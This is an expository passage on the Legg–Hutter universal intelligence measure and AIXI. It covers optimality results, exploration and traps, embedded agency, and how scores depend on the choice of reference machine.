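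Legg and Hutter next consider an agent they call *basic*, which keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average for its current observation, and otherwise acts at random. They rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue because almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture.

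The basic agent does poorly in the *alternation* environment. The agent can choose "up" or "down", sees nothing, and gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The reward halves each round, which keeps the total below 1. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic agent's table has only one entry per action, and the reward also depends on the previous action. Once "down" has earned a reward, the agent mostly repeats it and gets nothing. It would do worse than the random agent, which switches half the time.

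An agent called *2back* keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can discover that switching actions earns reward. Legg and Hutter rank it above the basic agent because it can adapt to every regularity the basic agent can, and to others.

The *slide* environment requires planning. At the bottom of a playground slide, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down in the next round whatever it does and collects a larger reward. In the first two rounds, resting twice gives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding gives 0 + 1/4. Climbing is more than five times better, but the agent has to give up the first round's reward. Both the basic agent and 2back consider only the next reward, so they stay at the bottom except when a random action sends them up. The last agent, *2forward*, has the same memory as 2back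 but picks the action with the highest estimated total over the next two rewards, so it learns to climb. Legg and Hutter rank it highest of the five.

The order matches intuition, but the case for it is informal, since Legg and Hutter calculate no scores. 2back has a larger table to fill, so in an environment where only the current observation matters, it would probably learn more slowly than the basic agent and lose some early reward. Its advantage in environments like alternation plausibly outweighs that loss, but this is unproved. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents, it is usually hard to determine from theory which scores higher.

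Legg and Hutter do not place humans in the ranking. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than people, and say that only experiments could settle it.

### Where the formula came from

The measure grew out of Hutter's work on an ideal agent. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he introduced AIXI, an incomputable agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior. He also defined an *intelligence order relation*, by which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the universal prior is at least as high in every circumstance. He restated this relation in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007).

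This relation leaves some pairs of agents unranked, because each may do better than the other in some circumstances. Υ measures only the expected reward from the start of the interaction, as a single number, so it can compare any two agents. Hutter built the order relation to reflect AIXI's equations, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from that relation, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

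Legg and Hutter first sketched the definition in a two-page paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). Their 2006 paper gave the full formula and a ranking of agents. The 2007 paper lengthened the ranking and added the slide, a long comparison with human and animal testing, and replies to critics.

Some conference listeners told Legg and Hutter that the formula was obviously wrong, and others said that everyone already knew it. The two researchers concede that it follows fairly directly if one accepts reinforcement learning as the right framework and adds Occam's razor and some complexity theory. They say their contribution was to combine these parts and argue that the result deserves the name "intelligence".

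### Rewards and punishments

Later researchers changed parts of the formula to solve particular problems, one of which is that the original scale has no natural zero. An agent that ignores its rewards still gets a positive score, because some environments reward it by chance and others reward every agent. Leike explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns a perfect minimiser of reward into a perfect maximiser. A score near the bottom therefore does not show a lack of ability, and the lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that seeks as little reward as possible.

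Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards range from −1 to 1, with negative rewards as punishments. They allow only environments in which every agent's expected total reward converges to a number between −1 and 1, which excludes, for example, an environment that alternates rewards of 1 and −1 forever. Each agent has a *dual*, which acts as the original would if it saw every reward with its sign reversed. Each environment also has a dual, with the signs of its rewards reversed. An agent's value in a dual environment is the negative of the dual agent's value in the original environment.

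For these values to cancel in the sum, an environment and its dual must have the same weight. Alexander and Hutter show how to adapt a reference machine to guarantee this. Every program on the adapted machine begins with the keyword POS or NEG, and switching the keyword turns an environment into its dual without changing the program's length. On such a machine, the dual of an agent π scores −Υ(π). An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0. For example, if an agent that always presses the same button earns 0.3 in one environment, it loses 0.3 in the dual environment.

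The symmetry gives a reason to prefer some reference machines over others, though many machines satisfy it. The symmetry also gives some agents negative intelligence. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to a person who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every question right. They accept both Υ and its absolute value as valid measures, the first of performance and the second of how consistently an agent can push its reward to either extreme.

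### Letting environments vote

In the Legg–Hutter sum, a large win in one environment can outweigh small losses in many others of similar weight. This makes it hard to prove general facts about how one agent's intelligence relates to another's. Alexander's 2019 paper therefore replaces the numerical score with a vote among environments on which of two agents is more intelligent. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more there, or for a tie. In the toy example, the specialist's win in the ten-bit environment would count the same whether the margin was 0.9 or 0.001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 leaves it otherwise equivalent.

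The obvious obstacle is a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With a finite number of voters and at least three options, any voting rule makes one voter a dictator if it meets two reasonable conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, and it ranks any two options based only on how the voters rank those two. But with infinitely many voters, some rules meet both conditions without a dictator.

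Each of these rules uses an *ultrafilter*, a collection of sets of environments called winning blocs. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more reward form a winning bloc. The empty set is never a winning bloc, and any set of environments that contains a winning bloc is also one. The environments that two winning blocs share also form a winning bloc. For any set of environments, either that set or its complement is a winning bloc.

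These rules guarantee a consistent ranking. If A beats B in one winning bloc and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and those shared environments also form a winning bloc. The rules also let Alexander prove results about teams. For example, if a team acts as its first member when the first observation is even and as its second member when it is odd, replacing both members with more intelligent agents always makes the team more intelligent. This can fail when the size of a win matters, because a new member may owe its higher score to environments where the other member acts.

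Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but nobody can construct one explicitly, so the method cannot in general rank two actual agents. Alexander also proved that every team of this kind is exactly as intelligent as one of its two members, even if the team combines the strengths of both.

### Restricting the measure to games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber wanted a practical measure and saw two main limitations in Legg and Hutter's: no computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and the formula doesn't account for how long an agent takes to act. Two agents with the same policy get the same score, even if one needs so much computation that it would never make a move in practice. Legg and Hutter left out computing resources on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just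 because its brain was smaller.

Schaul and colleagues restrict the environments to games, which must end after a finite number of moves and have a limited score. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a computer can estimate:

complexity of a game = length of its description + logarithm of its expected running time

The description does not have to be the shortest one possible. A tester picks games at random, giving simpler ones a higher probability, and averages the agent's results. The estimate improves with more games, and the tester can stop at any time.

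The agent also has a time limit for each game, which Schaul and colleagues split into a learning phase and an evaluation phase, with only the evaluation phase counting towards its score. The agent decides when to switch and cannot switch back. One that learns by trial and error can practise for most of the time, while one that reasons from the start can skip the practice. Schaul and colleagues had considered dividing the agent's reward by the time it used, but an agent could exploit this by making random moves extremely fast. Scoring agents on their improvement would encourage them to play badly at first.

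The weights then depend on the language the tester uses to describe the games. The example description of tic-tac-toe in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition is two pages long, while a description in Ludi, a language designed for board games, takes six lines.

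## AIXI and what has been proved about its optimality

AIXI, the incomputable agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Hutter's early theorems suggested that it was the ideal for intelligent behaviour. Later work showed that some of those theorems guarantee very little, and that AIXI does not meet other standards of optimality.

### How AIXI chooses an action

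AIXI starts with the universal prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule after each percept. It then computes the total reward expected from taking each available action now and choosing optimally afterwards, and takes the action with the highest total.

The weighted environments together form the lottery that Legg and Hutter described. The literature calls it the *mixture* and writes it as ξ (the Greek letter xi):

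ξ(percepts | actions) = the sum of 2^−K(μ) × μ(percepts | actions) over all environments μ

For an agent with two rounds to live, the first action is the a₁ that gives the highest value of:

Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) [(r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)]

Here *a*, *e* and *r* are the action, percept and reward in each round. Σ(e₁) sums over all possible first percepts, and max(a₂) takes the best second action. The maximum comes after the first sum because the agent sees the first percept before it chooses its second action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the general rule, which alternates sums and maxima up to the agent's last round. In this literature the agent moves first in each round, but who moves first isn't important.

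Suppose only two environments are possible, A and B, and each has two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.4 in both environments. The right lever always gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The program for A has 3 bits and the program for B has 4, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, and the agent starts with a probability of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

| First pull | Reward | Probability | Best second pull | Total reward |
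|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 1 | Left, for 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right | 1 | 1/3 | Right, for 1 | 2.0 |
| Right | 0 | 2/3 | Left, for 0.4 | 0.4 |

Pulling right first is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.93, so the agent pulls right. The right lever has a lower expected reward in the first round alone, 0.33 against 0.4, but the agent learns from the result which lever to pull next. If the program for B had 6 bits, B's probability would be only 1/9. Pulling right first would then be worth 0.58, and the agent would pull left twice. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI gets no bonus for exploring. It explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring.

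### Why AIXI has the highest score

A policy's Υ is its value in the mixture, and AIXI is by definition the best policy there:

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ) ≤ V(AIXI, ξ) = Υ(AIXI)

The proof that AIXI maximizes Υ requires both to use the same reference machine, the same class of environments and the same treatment of later rewards. The result follows from the two definitions, so it is not evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Other agents can still beat AIXI in particular environments. For example, a chess program that knows the rules from the start will beat AIXI while AIXI is still learning them.

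Most theorems about AIXI allow a reward between 0 and 1 in every round, discount later rewards, and rescale the total so that a policy's value also lies between 0 and 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that, in this setting, ordinary programs can achieve values as close to AIXI's as anyone likes. A program can store AIXI's response to every possible history of the first *k* rounds in a table and act arbitrarily after that. With a discount rate of 0.95 and a table covering 100 rounds, its value is within 0.006 of AIXI's. The program exists because the table is finite, but nobody knows how to fill the table in.

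*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history, including one that ends early. A best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. If it is not continuous, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button in round *t*, and 0 if it never does, then no policy is best, because pressing one round later always gives more utility but never pressing gives none.

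### Pareto optimality

An agent that knew its true environment could follow the best policy for it from the start. AIXI has to learn which environment it is in, so researchers have looked for standards of optimality that a learning agent could meet.

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. But in 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that when the class of environments contains all computable ones, every policy has it, including one that always takes the same action.

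The proof constructs a "buddy environment" for any given policy. Suppose the button-presser were not Pareto optimal. Some rival policy would then do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. To do better, the rival must at some point choose a different action after a history that both policies can produce. The buddy environment replays the percepts from that history, then gives a reward of 1 in every later round if the agent's next action is to press the usual button, and 0 forever otherwise. Since the two policies earn the same rewards until that action, the rival does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

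The environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so a program can run it even if the policy it favors is incomputable. It also has finitely many states, so the proof works for much smaller classes of environments too.

*Balanced Pareto optimality* avoids this problem by letting weighted gains in some environments offset weighted losses in others, so a buddy environment with a long program counts for little. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that this standard is equivalent to having the highest Υ. AIXI meets the standard when Υ is defined with AIXI's own reference machine, but can fail it badly when Υ is defined with another, because some reference machines make AIXI follow almost any policy.

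### What AIXI learns

A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible in each of them, even when some other agent chose the earlier actions. Hutter proved in 2002 that if a self-optimising policy exists for a class, even if nobody knows what it is, then the Bayesian agent that AIXI's formula gives for that class is also self-optimising.

This theorem applies in some restricted settings, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state contains everything relevant to the future and the agent can always get from any state to any other. An agent of AIXI's type learns to act optimally in all of these processes, provided it looks further ahead as time goes on. But no policy is self-optimising for all computable environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI in the setting Hutter designed it for.

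AIXI does have *on-policy convergence* in that setting. While it follows its own policy, its estimate of its future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. This extends the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, but covers only the actions AIXI takes. An agent that always pulls the left lever will correctly expect a reward of 0.4 per round but never learn the right lever's reward.

### When AIXI stops exploring

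*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards that compare an agent with the best policy available from its current position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

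Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

The lever example shows how this can happen. In an endless game with a discount rate of 0.95, trying the right lever is worthwhile only if the probability of B is above about 3.2 percent. If B's program is five bits longer than A's, its probability is 1/33, or about 3.0 percent, so the agent pulls left. The left lever gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent learns nothing and makes the same choice in the next round. If it is in B, it gets 0.4 a round forever instead of 1.

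The agent is right, according to its own prior, to leave some possibilities untested. Exploring means giving up immediate reward, and discounting limits the value of any discovery, so some possibilities are too improbable to be worth testing. This behavior is a failure only by a standard that ignores the prior and the reward lost by exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least when the discount function is computable. In their proof, pressing "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, and pressing "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run lowers its value by a fixed amount. With a discount rate of 0.95, it must stop pressing "down" six times in a row after some round. A second environment is the same until that round, but from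 then on the sixth "down" in a row, and every one after it, gives a reward of 1. The policy never makes that run, so it gets the same percepts in both environments. Its value in the second is at most 1/2, while always pressing "down" has a value of more than 3/4.

They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Their argument resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors. An environment can run the policy and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses, so an agent following the policy never receives a reward.

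### Agents that explore enough

The proof about the two buttons depends on there being a last round in which the policy makes a long run of "down". A policy that acts partly at random need not have a last such round. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* in round *t* explores less and less often but never stops entirely.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with randomness, as long as its planning horizon does not keep growing. Leike and Hutter had listed this as impossible in 2015. Inq usually acts like AIXI, but it sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan chosen to change its beliefs as much as possible. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more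 likely it is to follow it. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring falls to zero.

Lattimore designed an earlier agent, BayesExp, in 2013 that also explores to gain information. It explores in bursts whenever the expected gain is above a threshold that falls over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the distance it looks ahead grows more slowly than its age.

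*Thompson sampling* is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean. The method isn't strongly optimal. In one of their examples, the agent keeps returning to a detour that never improves its reward, because there is always another possible environment in which the detour has just become worthwhile.

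Leike and colleagues also give an example where Thompson sampling does much worse than a Bayesian agent. With illustrative numbers, there are 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. The agent doesn't know which lever gives 1. With a discount rate of 0.95, the Bayesian agent always pulls the first lever, and over 100 rounds it earns 1 unit less than it would have earned by always pulling the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and earns about 50 units less.

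Thompson sampling can have a Υ very close to AIXI's if it uses a different prior. The class of environments in most of this work is large enough to contain the mixture. If the agent gives the mixture a prior probability near 1, it will nearly always draw the mixture and act as AIXI would. It still draws other environments occasionally, which is enough for asymptotic optimality in mean. Thompson sampling and AIXI can therefore have almost the same Υ, although only Thompson sampling eventually learns to act well in every environment in the class.

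*Traps*, parts of an environment that an agent can enter but not leave, weaken all these guarantees. If every policy earns nothing in a trap, an agent stuck there counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain something valuable. They also prove a stronger result. In environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, and under mild conditions on the discount, Thompson sampling's average loss per round shrinks to zero compared with the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment.

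Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about the danger of traps in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that a neglected action has become rewarding. For any event, with probability 1, the agent either makes the event happen or eventually loses any real chance to do so. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

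An alternative agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, but an agent can meet it without testing every danger for itself. Υ also treats traps more sensibly than the asymptotic standards, because it counts reward from the first round, and an agent that walks into a trap loses the reward it would have earned later.

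| Standard | What it requires | Does AIXI meet it? | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No policy is as good everywhere and better somewhere | Yes | Nothing, since every policy meets it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | Highest Υ | Yes, by construction | Depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimising | Value approaches the best possible after any history | Only for classes where some policy does | Useful for restricted classes, but impossible for all computable environments |
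| On-policy convergence | Predictions of its own value become correct | Yes | Does not cover untried actions |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Average gap shrinks to zero | No | BayesExp meets it, but explores traps |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | Expected gap shrinks to zero | No | Thompson sampling meets it, with the same danger |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 | No | Inq meets it, with the same danger; no deterministic policy can |

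### Computable and simplified versions

AIXI is incomputable because the universal prior is. Wyeth and Hutter note that finding AIXI's exact choice of action may belong to a higher level of incomputability, where even a program that revises its answer forever might never settle on the right one. This is because two actions can have values so close that no finite calculation shows which is higher. The problem is easier if the agent can accept any action that is nearly the best.

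Hutter's 2000 paper also describes AIXItl, a computable version limited to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward, then follows the one with the highest estimate. By Hutter's order relation, it does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof. Its computing time per round is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, and 2^*l* is about 10³⁰ even for programs of only 100 bits.

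In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built Monte Carlo AIXI, a version of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. It replaces the class of all programs with a family of predictors that use only recent history, and it samples possible futures instead of adding up all of them. It learned to play several small games, but it cannot find regularities that depend on events further back than its predictors use.

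Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of the planning that AIXI does. It learns to predict both its environment and its own behaviour, estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then acted as usual, and picks the best. As its choices improve, its predictions of itself improve too, so looking one step ahead can eventually be enough. Catt and colleagues' proof of this relied on assumptions they had not justified. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed those assumptions by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. The modified agent's value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible.

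Kim and Lee also removed the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, considers programs that predict its total reward over the next *H* rounds from the history and the action it is about to take. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total. The true total is unknown until *H* rounds later, so AIQI uses several predictors in rotation, and each predicts again only after its last result is known. With a discount rate of 0.95 and a permitted gap of 0.1, their theorem calls for predicting about 150 rounds ahead and acting at random no more than once in 2,000 rounds.

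AIQI eventually stays within the permitted gap with probability 1, provided its candidate predictors include the correct one. It lacks AIXI's self-optimising property because, if another agent chose the earlier actions, AIQI learns what those actions earned under that agent's policy. It also never stops taking some random actions, so it will eventually fall into any trap that repeatedly comes within reach of a short run of them.

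### AIXI's place in the world

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so no environment it considers can contain AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running their mind. A real AI system runs on a computer that other things in the world can damage or alter. AIXI has no hypothesis that correctly describes being in this situation or meeting another AIXI.

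The most direct fix is to treat actions as part of the data. *Joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so a single program can generate both. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail in a simple environment where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on a high probability that the reward will match the action. An adversary has to choose those actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for all deterministic environments, but whether it does so for environments that involve chance is still open.

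Another repair enlarges the class of environments to include the agent. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. An AIXI with access to this oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can reason about other agents like itself. A program can approximate one such oracle by revising its answers, and no one has shown as good a way to approximate the original AIXI.

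In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine reflective oracles with self-prediction. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing both the agent and everything around it. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and learns about itself from what it does. With the oracle, the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses even when that universe contains other agents of the same kind. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth, even though the other agents are also learning and predicting its behavior.

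An embedded agent can cooperate with an identical copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defection even between copies, because neither player's choice causes the other's. The embedded agent can cooperate because it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always leads the agent to expect some connection between its own policy and its surroundings, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. They regard this as rational, but defenders of causal decision theory would object that choosing an action because it is evidence of a good outcome is different from choosing it for its effects.

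The new framework answers the objection that AIXI cannot belong to its own class of environments, but it still assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter consider this assumption the serious limitation of agents built on reflective oracles. An agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to seek a faster computer or a better algorithm, so it is unclear what the theory implies about a real system that could improve itself.

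## How the score depends on the choice of universal computer

AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score only if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. The machine determines how long each environment's program is, and therefore how much the environment counts. In the toy sum, the programs for the three environments had 3, 5 and 10 bits, but on a second universal machine they could have 10, 5 and 3.

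| Environment | Bits on first machine | Bits on second machine | Generalist's value | Added on second machine | Specialist's value | Added on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.0188 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 1.0 | 0.1250 |
| Υ | | | | 0.032 | | 0.128 |

On the first machine, the generalist scores 0.119 and the specialist 0.017. On the second, the specialist scores four times as much as the generalist, although neither agent's behavior or rewards have changed.

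This reversal is consistent with the invariance theorem, since no complexity changed by more than 7 bits, but a 7-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by 128. If complexities on two machines differ by up to *c* bits, an agent's score can rise or fall by a factor of up to 2^c. The theorem therefore guarantees that a ranking will hold only when one agent scores more than 4^c times as much as the other, which is 16,384 times for 7 bits. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes thousands of bits. No agent can outscore another by the factor required for a difference that large, because every agent gets some reward from simple environments that give it regardless of the agent's actions.

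### Why a few bits matter more to an agent than to a predictor

Changing the universal computer causes Solomonoff induction to make at most a fixed number of extra errors. This is because the data keep arriving regardless of what it predicts, and each error reduces the weight of the programs that caused it.

An agent's actions affect what data it receives, so a false belief about an action it never takes can last forever. A single action can also greatly reduce its future reward. Suppose there are two doors, the first leading to a reward of 1 in every round and the second to a reward of 0, with no way back from either. A predictor that wrongly expects the second door to give the reward makes one error when it watches someone walk through, and then predicts correctly. An agent with the same belief also makes only one error, but it walks through the door itself and receives no reward in any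 later round.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter use this difference to show that AIXI has no invariance theorem of its own. They construct universal machines that make AIXI behave very badly, including one that can make it behave in almost any way the designer wants.

### The dogmatic prior

The designer starts with any computable policy, such as always pulling the left of two levers, and builds an environment ν around it. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν produces the same percepts as the ordinary universal mixture ξ. The first time the agent deviates, the reward drops to 0 and stays there, a condition Leike and Hutter call hell. A program can run this environment because the policy is computable, which lets the program check every action against it.

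The designer then combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

ε is a small positive number. The mixture ξ′ still gives some weight to every computable environment, because ξ does, so it is a universal mixture. Its weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.

With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.005 for ξ. Dividing by their total gives ν a probability of about 99 percent. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes can change their relative probability. After a million rounds of obedience, the agent still assigns a probability of about 99 percent to disobedience leading to hell.

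The values below are on a scale where 1 is the best possible future:

value of deviating ≤ 0.990 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

value of obeying = what the policy would earn in the ordinary mixture

AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects a value above 0.01 from obeying. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a *dogmatic prior* because the risk of hell makes AIXI follow whatever policy the designer chose.

If AIXI has a dogmatic prior that favors the left lever, it will pull that lever forever for a reward of 0.4 per round and never learn whether the right lever gives 1. Leike and Hutter's example is a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the policy favored by the prior gets only every third bit right, AIXI's average reward is 1/3, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. The construction also works against other Bayesian agents if the designer can freely reweight their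 priors.

For prediction, the dogmatic machine is barely different from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run any program written for the ordinary machine using −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. Solomonoff induction on this machine would therefore make at most seven more errors on any computable sequence than the ordinary guarantee allows. But the same 7 bits can make AIXI follow the dogma's prescribed policy for its entire lifetime.

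### A machine on which every agent ties

A second construction, the *indifference prior*, makes all actions equally good. It applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* rounds and, in the simplest case, two possible actions, 0 and 1. The machine treats the first *m* bits of every program as a mask. In each round where the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program.

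For a lifetime of three rounds there are eight masks, all with equal weight. Whether the agent plays 0, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1, the environment receives each of the eight possible action sequences with equal weight. Learning doesn't help, because each round has its own mask bit, which the agent can't infer from earlier rounds. Every agent's expected reward therefore equals that of an agent acting at random on the original machine.

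This machine is much stranger than the dogmatic one because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. For a lifetime of a million rounds, every program must be more than a million bits long. If the agent lives longer than *m* rounds, its later actions matter again. Leike and Hutter themselves consider the machine unnatural.

### How far scores can move

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior stops following the chosen policy if its expected future reward falls below ε. To delay this, Leike and Hutter choose a number of rounds after which discounted rewards hardly matter. Only finitely many histories are possible up to that point, and the policy still has some expected reward after each one, so they can set ε below the smallest of these amounts. AIXI's value in any environment is then as close as they like to the policy's own value. Three results about the Legg–Hutter measure follow.

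The first result (Corollary 13) keeps the measure fixed and changes AIXI's machine. Some computable policy scores very close to the lowest possible Υ. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy also scores close to the minimum, even though it maximises expected reward under its own prior.

The second (Corollary 14) keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. The designer works out AIXI's first action and builds an environment where that action earns zero reward forever and any other earns the maximum forever. If this environment has 99 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The symmetric reference machines that Alexander and Hutter proposed would cancel the effect of this trap, because the agent has to act before any reward can distinguish the environment from its dual. However, a trap placed after the first reward could still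 work.

The third result (Corollary 15) is that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The maximum is the highest score any agent can achieve on that machine, which may be low.

Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) had already shown the bias in the measure with a simpler construction. Hibbard picks one environment and builds a universal machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1". Programs for the original machine still work, but each must be preceded by a long string of zeros. With eight zeros, the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have less than 0.01. An agent's score is then within 0.01 of half its value in the chosen environment.

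If the reference machine gives chess most of the weight, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum, so Legg and Hutter's very low ranking of it holds only for some reference machines. Hibbard makes a version of this argument in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, published in a journal issue dated 2009. He concludes that avoiding bias in the measure requires a constraint on the reference machine.

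Weighting all environments equally would not solve the problem, because the no-free-lunch theorems have a counterpart for agents. Hibbard considers environments with a finite number of states, none of which recurs during a run. For every such environment that gives a reward of 1 at some point, there is another that gives 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. The agent can't have learned which one it is in, because it has never been in that state before. When all environments of the same size count equally, every agent therefore gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

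Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually avoid choosing a universal machine by proving only theorems that hold for all of them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts the same rule for a theory of physics, counting as predictions only results that hold for every universal machine. Under this rule, the Legg–Hutter measure could almost never determine which of two agents is more intelligent. If two deterministic agents ever respond differently to the same history while rewards still count, each has a buddy environment that favours it over the other. A machine that gives enough weight to one of these environments will rank the agent favoured there higher.

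### Simple machines and short compilers

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that choosing a different universal computer could change the ranking of agents. They suggested limiting the computer's complexity, measured for example by its number of states and symbols, and expected that switching between simple computers would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents.

A limit of this kind would exclude some absurd machines. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a computer with the results of a million coin tosses built into it. The program "0" prints the tosses, and any program that starts with "1" runs as usual on an ordinary machine, so the computer is still universal. The probability that a random program prints those tosses rises from about 2^−1,000,000 to at least 1/2. But specifying this computer requires writing out a million random bits, which would exceed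 any reasonable limit on complexity.

Hutter had suggested a related test in 2005, which is that the chosen machine should have a short compiler on some agreed machine. Leike and Hutter add the possibility of requiring a short compiler in the other direction too. Their calculations and Müller's example show which machines this would exclude:

| Machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Extra bits to imitate it on an ordinary machine |
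|---|---|---|
| Müller's computer with a million coin tosses | 1 | About a million |
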